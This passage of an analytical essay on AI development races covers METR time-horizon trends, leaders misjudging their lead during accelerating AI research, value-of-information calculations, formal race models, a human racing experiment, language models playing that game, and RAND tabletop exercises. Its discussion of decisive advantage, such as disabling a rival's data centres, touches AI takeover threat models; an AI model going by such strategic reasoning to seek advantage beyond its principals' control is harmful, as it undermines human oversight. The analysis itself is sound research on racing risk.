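METR's second report of the month is easier to read as evidence of steady growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and finds some capabilities still growing exponentially. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month lead makes the leader's horizon about 1.7 times as long as its rival's, and that ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does. In a tenfold takeoff, the doubling time would fall to about 12 days. If the leader's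 horizon were then 24 hours, a rival three months behind would have a horizon of about eight minutes.

The trend seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

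But AI does much worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely on tasks that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. If people still have to choose which research is worth doing, their judgement may limit the pace of research however fast everything else becomes.

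ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much this could matter by changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model. The original has every kind of research judgement improve quickly. In the revised version, AI learns much more slowly to tell whether a good test result reflects something of real value. AI that surpasses top experts in every field then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This postpones takeoff by 20 months but does not prevent it.

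*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy everyday work. It is weaker evidence against METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured how fast models were improving rather than how long they could work alone.

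### A leader that misjudges its own pace

A leader may not notice that takeoff has begun. As noted earlier, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards. Zinner found that this admission, added on 2 November, was still in the version of the prospectus filed on 10 November. The admission describes something that happened, so it is better evidence than the original warning, which meant little because companies warn investors about many things that may never happen.

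Anthropic explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a factor of 1.97, calculated from the private version of the same report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. Even so, Anthropic, with full access to its own data, could not say with confidence whether the acceleration had reached a factor of two.

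Outside experts also failed to foresee the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace had hardly changed, and that the acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models.

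A leader that doesn't notice its research speeding up can pause too late. Suppose it plans to stop just before a threshold it believes is four months away. If its research has doubled in speed without its knowledge, it will get there in two. If it discovers this a month later, it will have gone about two months of ordinary progress past the point where it meant to stop. To guard against this, it would have to slow down earlier than its best estimate suggests, which would use up some of its lead.

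A company may also misjudge its lead. If AI has sped up its research more than it realises, it is further ahead than it thinks and may race as a precaution against a rival it has already left behind. But if AI is speeding up its rivals' research too, their unreleased models are better than past gaps suggest, and the company's lead may be shorter than it thinks.

### Whether a mistake can be repaired

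In a gradual takeoff, a leader can usually recover from losing first place. If research runs only two or three times faster than normal, a leader that stays slowed down for a month too long falls behind by two or three months of ordinary progress. American companies have repeatedly closed gaps like that. Leaks and the rapid growth of computing power also shrink leads, so the leader can risk slowing down based on a rough estimate of its lead.

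Those who fear a decisive advantage expect this to stop during takeoff. A 30-month lead might let the leader disable a rival's data centres, or widen the gap until nobody could close it. Anthropic gave a related warning about a joint pause in its June report on self-improving AI, which Goldstein quotes: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

Whether a gap of 30 months would be decisive depends on how quickly the leader could use it. In the takeoff example, the rival reaches the leader's month-3 capability at month 6. The leader is twice as far past the threshold by then, but both can now do anything that requires only the month-3 level, such as defend well against cyberattacks. To win for good, the leader would have to do something within those three months that its rival could not undo. A cyberattack might take days, but building weapons or factories would take much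 longer, and so might the political decision to use them. A three-month lead therefore looks decisive only if software alone can settle the contest.

A leader can work out its break-even probability of a short lead without being sure which kind of takeoff to expect. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of the last row of the table above, where being overtaken is as bad as a catastrophe and the chances of catastrophe double, and an 80% chance that the original figures hold. Its break-even probability then falls from 37.5% to 30%, so the possibility of a decisive advantage changes its decision only if it puts the chance of a short lead between those two figures.

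## What better knowledge of rivals is worth

A leader whose estimate of its lead is close to the break-even probability can easily choose wrongly, so it may want to learn more about its rivals before it commits. The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected loss falls if it can learn something before choosing.

In the worked example, racing has an expected loss of 20 whatever the lead, while slowing has an expected loss of 5 with a long lead and 45 with a short one. If long and short leads are equally likely, a leader that follows the expected-value rule races and expects to lose 20. If it could learn the length of its lead first, it would slow with a long lead and race with a short one. Its expected loss would be the average of 5 and 20, or 12.5, so perfect knowledge is worth 7.5. The whole gain comes from cases where the lead is long, because the leader would have raced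 with a short lead anyway.

| Chance that the lead is short | Choice without more knowledge | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with perfect knowledge | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Slow | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 37.5% | Either | 20 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| 50% | Race | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | Race | 20 | 18.5 | 1.5 |

Better knowledge of rivals is worth most to a leader at the break-even probability. A leader that is already 90% sure of its lead gains little, because the news probably wouldn't change its decision. Most estimates of America's lead over China would allow a one-month delay, so an American government considering one has less reason to wait for better figures than an American company unsure about its nearest competitor.

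### Signals that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the leader can get a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether its lead is long or short. If the signal indicates a short lead, the leader races and expects to lose 20. If it indicates a long lead, the lead still has a 20% chance of being short, so the leader slows and expects to lose 13. When long and short leads are equally likely, the signal indicates each half the time. The average loss is then 16.5, and the signal is worth 3.5, less than half as much as perfect knowledge.

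A signal that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the leader would race whatever it showed. Even when the signal points to a long lead, there is still a 40% chance that the lead is short, and slowing would have an expected loss of 21. The signal has value only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time, and each percentage point of accuracy above that adds 0.2 to its value.

Accuracy alone does not determine what a signal is worth, because slowing with a short lead is a costlier error (25) than racing with a long one (15). Let *h* be the chance that the signal recognises a long lead, and *m* the chance that it mistakes a short lead for a long one. With even odds, and as long as the result is positive,

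value of the signal = ½ × (15*h* − 25*m*).

A signal that identifies only one long lead in five, but never reports a short lead as long, is right 60% of the time. It is still worth 1.5, because the leader can safely slow down the few times it indicates a long lead. A leader choosing between two equally accurate sources should prefer the one that tends to overestimate the rival.

The value also depends on how confident the leader must be before it slows. A leader that slows only if it is 95% confident of a long lead gains nothing from a signal that is right 80% of the time. Two independent signals of this kind that both indicated a long lead would raise its confidence from 50% to 94%, still too low for it to slow. For a leader that follows the expected-value rule, the second signal adds only 0.8 to the 3.5 from the first. It would usually add even less if both signals came from comparing the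 same public models, because they would tend to be wrong together.

### Waiting for the signal

Better knowledge usually takes time to arrive. Suppose the leader races while it waits, and each month of racing uses up a quarter of the 15 units that slowing with a long lead would save. The table shows what a signal is worth under these assumptions, at even odds.

| How often the signal is right | Arrives at once | After one month | After two months | After three months |
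|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Always | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

A signal that is right 80% of the time and arrives immediately is worth almost as much as perfect knowledge that arrives two months later. If AI research is speeding up, waiting does more harm, because the leader builds more dangerous systems in each month of racing and the signal is further out of date when it arrives.

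But the leader can start slowing down before it knows how long its lead is. In the earlier example of delays of up to four months, the expected loss was 20 for racing, 13.5 for a two-month delay and 25 for a four-month delay. Suppose the leader starts to slow now and learns after one month whether its lead is longer than four months. It then completes the four-month delay if the lead is longer, and otherwise resumes full speed after the second month. Its expected loss is 11, the same as if it had known from the first day, because it would have delayed for at least two months in either case.

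Being able to change a decision later has its own value, which economists call option value. A leader that had to choose between a four-month delay and none would race, but if it can cut the delay short, it should begin one even though it doesn't yet know whether it will finish.

This works only if the leader can restart and is still ahead. The example includes a 5% chance that the lead is under a month, in which case the leader has already lost first place when the news arrives. Slowing down instead of stopping reduces this danger. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of computing power it spends on capability throughout takeoff arrives after 22 months instead of 18, so halving it for a few weeks would delay the company only slightly.

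A decision to race is harder to undo than a decision to slow down, because a leader that stops later will still have the models it built in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that pace themselves, capabilities above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A leader that slows down while it waits to learn more about its rivals therefore keeps more options open than one that waits at full speed, unless its lead may be very short.

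### When the leader's knowledge harms others

A signal can be worth more to the public than to the leader. The neutral planner described earlier counts a change of leader as a loss of 2, not 20. If a leader that would otherwise race gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, the planner's expected loss falls by 5.3 and the leader's falls by 3.5. Leaders will therefore tend to spend too little on finding out how close their rivals are.

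In other cases the public would be better off if the leader didn't know how long its lead was. Suppose a rival in front would be as careful as a leader that slows, and the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that its lead is short. The leader slows, but if it knew the length of its lead, it would race whenever the lead was short, to cut its own loss by five units. Its expected loss would fall from 11 to 9.5, but the planner's would rise from 5.6 to 9.5.

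So far we have assumed that the rival acts the same way whatever the leader knows. If the rival also learns the length of the lead, the knowledge can harm even the leader. Suppose the rival learns that the lead is short and takes fewer precautions to get ahead, and the leader follows, doubling the risk from racing to 40%. If the lead is long, the leader still slows and loses 5. The average loss is 22.5, which is 2.5 more than if neither side had known. A decision-maker acting alone can ignore information, so it can never expect to lose by having it. Ignoring the information would not prevent this leader's loss, because the rival would still act on it.

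*On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions*, a note on decision analysis, points out that acquiring information publicly can change the judgements its value depends on.

### A model in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

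The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is again the enmity between the teams. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, and every team gets 0. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They find one for each of three information conditions, with *n* teams and a maximum safety level of 1:

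- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ / (*e* × *n*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses Δ / *e*, where Δ is the gap between its capability and that of the team in second place.

Under full information, the leader bases its safety level on what the second team could gain by cutting corners. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap, Δ. Suppose the gap is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by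 cutting corners. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the second team would profit by overtaking it. The leader therefore accepts a 40% chance of disaster to stay in front.

A leader can take every precaution if it knows its gap is at least as large as the enmity, but takes none if it knows it is level with a rival. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from these formulas. A higher μ means differences in capability matter more and cutting corners matters less.

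| Enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has an even chance of winning anyway, and little reason to risk a disaster for slightly better odds. In the first row, a quarter of leaders are more careful with full information than with none, because they find that they are far ahead. The other three-quarters are less careful.

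When each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is high only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the risk can be high whenever the teams are close in capability, however strong they are. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. With low enmity and a low μ, private knowledge can be more dangerous, as in the third row.

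Complete ignorance has little relevance to AI companies in 2026. Armstrong and colleagues defended that condition in 2013 by arguing that developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company today can test its own best model, so it mainly has left to learn how good its rivals' models are. Their race model gives no general answer about what that knowledge is worth, but it does suggest that races with more teams are more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster under full information rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

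Reducing enmity lowers the danger under all three conditions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If the pledge covers half the prize, and the teams value those causes as much as their own profits, it halves the effective enmity. A leader with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. Bova and colleagues also find that teams rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities. A company could therefore sign before it knew the size of its lead, and both sides could learn it later with less danger.

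### When luck decides the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, so two level rivals can each take first place by being very slightly more reckless. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but the one with the higher score wins only with a certain probability. If its score is higher by *d*,

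chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Decisiveness is how much of the total prize a small lead at the finish secures, and here the lead secures it in the form of a better chance of winning everything. When *m* is zero, each state has an even chance regardless of its score. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the model becomes the earlier one.

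The effect is easiest to see when two states are exactly level and know it. Under the model's payoffs, each chooses a safety level of 2 / (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a score higher by 0.1 | Safety level of two level rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
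| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 100% |

At low decisiveness, even evenly matched rivals take every precaution, because the extra chance of winning from cutting corners isn't worth the added danger. So learning that they are close does no harm, and states that learn they are far apart compete less. If each state knows only its own capability, a weak one can't tell whether its rival is far ahead or equally weak. It cuts corners because it can probably win only if its rival is weak too.

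Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness exceeds about 6. As in the earlier model, the race is at least as safe when neither state knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own.

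The two papers agree where their assumptions coincide, since the newer model gives the older one's results when decisiveness is unlimited. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say they dropped two of the older model's assumptions. The first is that the most capable team is certain to win, and dropping it is enough to make public knowledge safer in many races. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions, because each state benefits less from its own care.

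The value to an AI leader of knowing more about its rivals therefore depends on how much a small lead affects who wins. Leads among American companies have been short-lived, which on this model favours letting rivals know how far apart they are. Takeoff could make a small lead matter more, and two companies that then discovered they were level would have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a similar change in any technology race, from uncertain early research to a final stage in which more effort reliably brings success. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

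### When firms can answer restraint with restraint

In both models, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does, so knowledge of its rival mainly helps a team judge whether cutting corners is worthwhile. In a longer race, a team can also use that knowledge to slow down when its rival slows down and speed up when its rival speeds up, which gives each team a reason to stay slow.

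Fudenberg and Koh's model allows this. In its middle range of danger, both racing and restraint are stable. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms each make restraint easier to sustain.

When progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, the lead that a firm builds by breaking a joint restraint lasts, because both firms race at the same speed once the other finds out. How much the lag matters depends on the danger:

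- When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint however short the lag is.
- In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough, provided that the danger does not become very high far above the safety threshold.
- When the danger is high, they can sustain it at any lag.

In the earlier example, the middle range ran from 0.5 to 1. If the danger is constant above the threshold, the longest tolerable lag in that example is 0.2 units of time at a danger of 0.7 and 0.6 units at a danger of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but increasing the danger by less than a third triples the length of secrecy that firms can tolerate. A firm that races unseen also exposes itself to the danger, so it gains less by cheating when the danger is greater.

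Better knowledge of rivals therefore matters to joint restraint mainly in the middle range, and even there it does not guarantee restraint. Both firms may still race at any lag, because a firm that expects its rival to race has little reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how quickly firms need to learn that a rival has stopped when stopping is permanent. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the technology they already have is safe to use. At some point, the danger of going further outweighs what a firm could gain even if its rival had stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

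If the news arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is too long, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, which is then certain to happen eventually. If the news arrives quickly, both firms stop, but each would prefer to stop second. They go somewhat past the safe stopping point, by at most an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

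In one example, racing would lead to a disaster after one unit of time on average. A firm gains by stopping first as long as the news reaches its rival in less than 15 units on average. At 15 units, the news has only a one-in-16 chance of arriving before a disaster. That chance is enough because the profits from stopping together are worth about 8.5 times as much as racing on. Slow news is a much smaller obstacle in this example than one might expect, but the example assumes that each firm is certain its rival would stop on hearing the news.

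Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With the other numbers unchanged, the result depends on the average delay:

- If the news takes more than about 2.3 units, the firms may agree to stop together at once, though they may also race until disaster.
- If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster.
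- If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm gains by stopping first.

Somewhat faster news about a rival can do harm. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk in the meantime, so it may prefer to stop on the agreed date. Faster news makes waiting less risky, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Once news is fast enough, though, the first firm to stop can expect its rival to follow before much harm is done.

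With these numbers, this harm arises only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never makes the outcome worse.

Stopping is also permanent in this model. A firm that stops can't respond if its rival carries on, so it needs a good deal of trust or very fast news of its rival's actions before it moves first. An AI company that pauses training can start again. If its rival carries on, the company loses the ground the rival gained before it noticed, so it can try a short pause on much weaker evidence than a permanent stop would require.

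## How people behave in experimental races

The models in the last few sections assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly and act on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how ordinary people behave in a similar race. The earlier contest experiments it reviews found that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes more of the prize. Few of those contests were repeated races in which a risky choice both speeds a player up and puts that player in more danger.

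### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices. To show their taste for risk, they first picked one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a certain 56p to an even chance of 4p or £1.40.

The participants then played in random pairs, each representing a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end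 won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe could also lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. At a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. If two players tied, both faced this risk, but a loser never did, no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

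| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players did slightly better by racing together. At the two higher risk levels, they would have earned far more by both choosing Safe, but they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

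### How much risk mattered

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han committed themselves to testing whether people play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. They added the 10% level later, and people chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often there. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and the regressions agree that Unsafe was most common at 10%.)

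That eight-point difference is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The 10% races took place months after most of the others, and 69% of their players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% races. In regressions that control for players' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Theory predicts a much stronger response to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever of four simple strategies earns most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe will make up 99% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model comes close to the real figures only when a great deal of random behaviour is added.

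The players' taste for risk did not predict their choices either. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015, which is practically zero. People who picked the safest gamble and people who picked the riskiest differed by only about five percentage points in how often they chose Unsafe, which could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis used the same data and shares two authors, Fernández Domingos and Han, with the original paper, so it is a check on the calculations and not an independent experiment. Still, the result makes it harder to blame the racing in this game on a reckless minority.

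### What leaders did with their leads

Players reacted mainly to what their rival had just done. If a player had chosen Safe in the last round and the scores were about level, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis gives a smaller figure, about 1.3, which falls just short of statistical significance. That analysis accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, so part of the apparent reaction may be due to risk-takers being paired by chance.

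The effect of being ahead or behind depended on the previous round. The table below, calculated from the regression estimates, shows how likely a player would be to choose Unsafe at other scores if they had an even chance of choosing it when level.

| Choices in the last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
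| Only the player chose Unsafe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, leaders were more careful and trailing players less so, as the paper's title suggests. But when they had chosen Unsafe themselves, leaders were, if anything, more likely than trailing players to keep racing. Averaged over all four situations, position made almost no difference.

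Even the result in the first row only just reaches statistical significance, and it no longer does if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Fernández Domingos and Han also found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Pham and colleagues sorted the players into four rough types. Half were aggressive starters who tended to match their rival's behavior, 39% were cautious starters, and only about 6% belonged to a type defined mainly by catching up.

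A leader in this game had good reason to use its lead for safety. A leader one step ahead could choose Safe once against a racing rival and still be in front, or twice and be level. At a maximum risk of 60%, each Safe choice in a nine-round race cut the winner's chance of a setback by nearly seven percentage points. But the leader did not know how many rounds were left, so a lead big enough for one Safe choice might be too small for the next three.

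Both players in the game also start level, and only Unsafe moves open a gap, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this follows largely from the rules and does not mean that leading makes people reckless. The experiment has no player comparable to a company that leads because it has more chips or better researchers, and such a company may have a quite different attitude to risk.

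### Being behind and fearing it

Both players always saw each other's steps, earnings, last move and current risk of a setback, so neither could misjudge a lead. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fearing a short lead has the same effect as being behind.

Leaders still had something to fear, since they could not see the rival's next move. The experiment's closest measure of that fear is the response to a rival's Unsafe move, and this response remained after controlling for the score. A leader may have taken the move as a warning that the rival was about to catch up, but may also have been retaliating or copying.

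Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the behaviour of trailing players as fear of falling behind, but the rules of the game could explain it more simply. Players who expected to lose had no setback to worry about and earned an extra 1.4 points from every Unsafe move, so they might have chosen Unsafe even if they felt no fear.

A better test would randomly give one player in each pair a head start, then hide the rival's progress from half of these leaders. If the leaders who couldn't see their rival's progress chose Unsafe more often than leaders with the same head start who could, the difference would directly measure precautionary racing. Assigning the head start at random would also separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of people who get ahead by racing.

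### From a £2 prize to a frontier company

Real AI developers differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less careful. They have far more to lose than £2, which may encourage caution, but they also have far more to win. They have boards, regulators and months to decide, while the players had two minutes per choice and no way to talk to each other. A company that is behind when the race ends might also get a second chance, which the players did not.

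The biggest difference between the game and a race between AI developers is that a setback in the game harms only whoever finishes first. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing a rival that always chooses Unsafe can expect about 17 points by staying half a step behind, but only 7 by matching the rival and tying. A trailing AI company would suffer from a disaster too, so the game provides little evidence about how it would weigh that risk.

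The experiment is therefore best read as evidence that people with no special liking for risk can end up racing when a rival races, even where both would gain by holding back. A 20-minute game cannot measure how strongly a company's management or a government would react.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

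In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which largely fits the fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described it as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the same problem as in the human data, which is that players that frequently choose Unsafe are the ones that become leaders. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt gave it an attitude to risk.

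The risk attitude described in the prompt affected the models' choices more than anything in the race. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company used such models to rehearse a race, their choices would mostly reflect the attitude it had written into the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but sensible-looking moves alone don't show that a model understood what it stood to lose.

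### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises are more realistic but give researchers less control over the conditions. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, players use cards and dice and act as AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project supports the widespread worry that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

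That conclusion comes from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Facilitators see how an argument develops and why a player changes course, which online experiments don't capture. But we can't tell from their impressions how often a leader with a comfortable lead slowed down, or whether it would have done so with a smaller one.

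The RAND Corporation has run exercises on a larger scale. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out to about 13 players per session.

One of these scenarios closely resembles the problem of a leader that is unsure of its rival. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six sessions in which participants advised the US president after intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company said it had already achieved artificial general intelligence and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether either claim was believable before they could say how much time America had.

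Their advice depended heavily on what they thought first place was worth. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American development or holding back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

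All of them had received the same intelligence, so they disagreed because they weighed the two dangers differently, much like leaders who use different losses in the worked example. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a breakthrough would give its owner a lasting lead. Predd and colleagues do not say how many people took each side. They also did not compare these sessions with a version in which the Chinese programme was further behind, so it is unknown how many of those who wanted to speed up would have slowed down if they had been surer of the American lead.

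## Misjudged leads in past arms races and the training pauses of 2026

The United States twice raced against a hostile power that it believed was close behind or already ahead, when that power had decided not to race. The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* describes both cases, relying mainly on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and on *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear war at RAND in the late 1950s.

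### The German bomb

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, so physicists who had fled to America had good reason to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb before anyone else. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt in a letter, and in October 1941 he approved an atomic programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

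Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The work would also have taken materials and labour from other weapons. *Are you really in a race?* adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Small-scale research on reactors continued.

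The Allies took almost two and a half years to find out that Germany was far from building a bomb. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg that showed this.

The work went on anyway. Germany had not yet surrendered, the United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned for the bomb to be used only if Japan refused to surrender. The United States dropped two bombs the following month.

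Roosevelt's decision to start the bomb programme is easier to defend than the decision to continue it. He approved it eight months before Germany decided against its own, when a German bomb was a real possibility, and a leader following the expected-value rule might well have done the same. The later history shows the risk of planning to race now and slow down once the lead is certain. By the time the Americans were certain, the project had acquired new purposes, and few people working on it wanted to stop.

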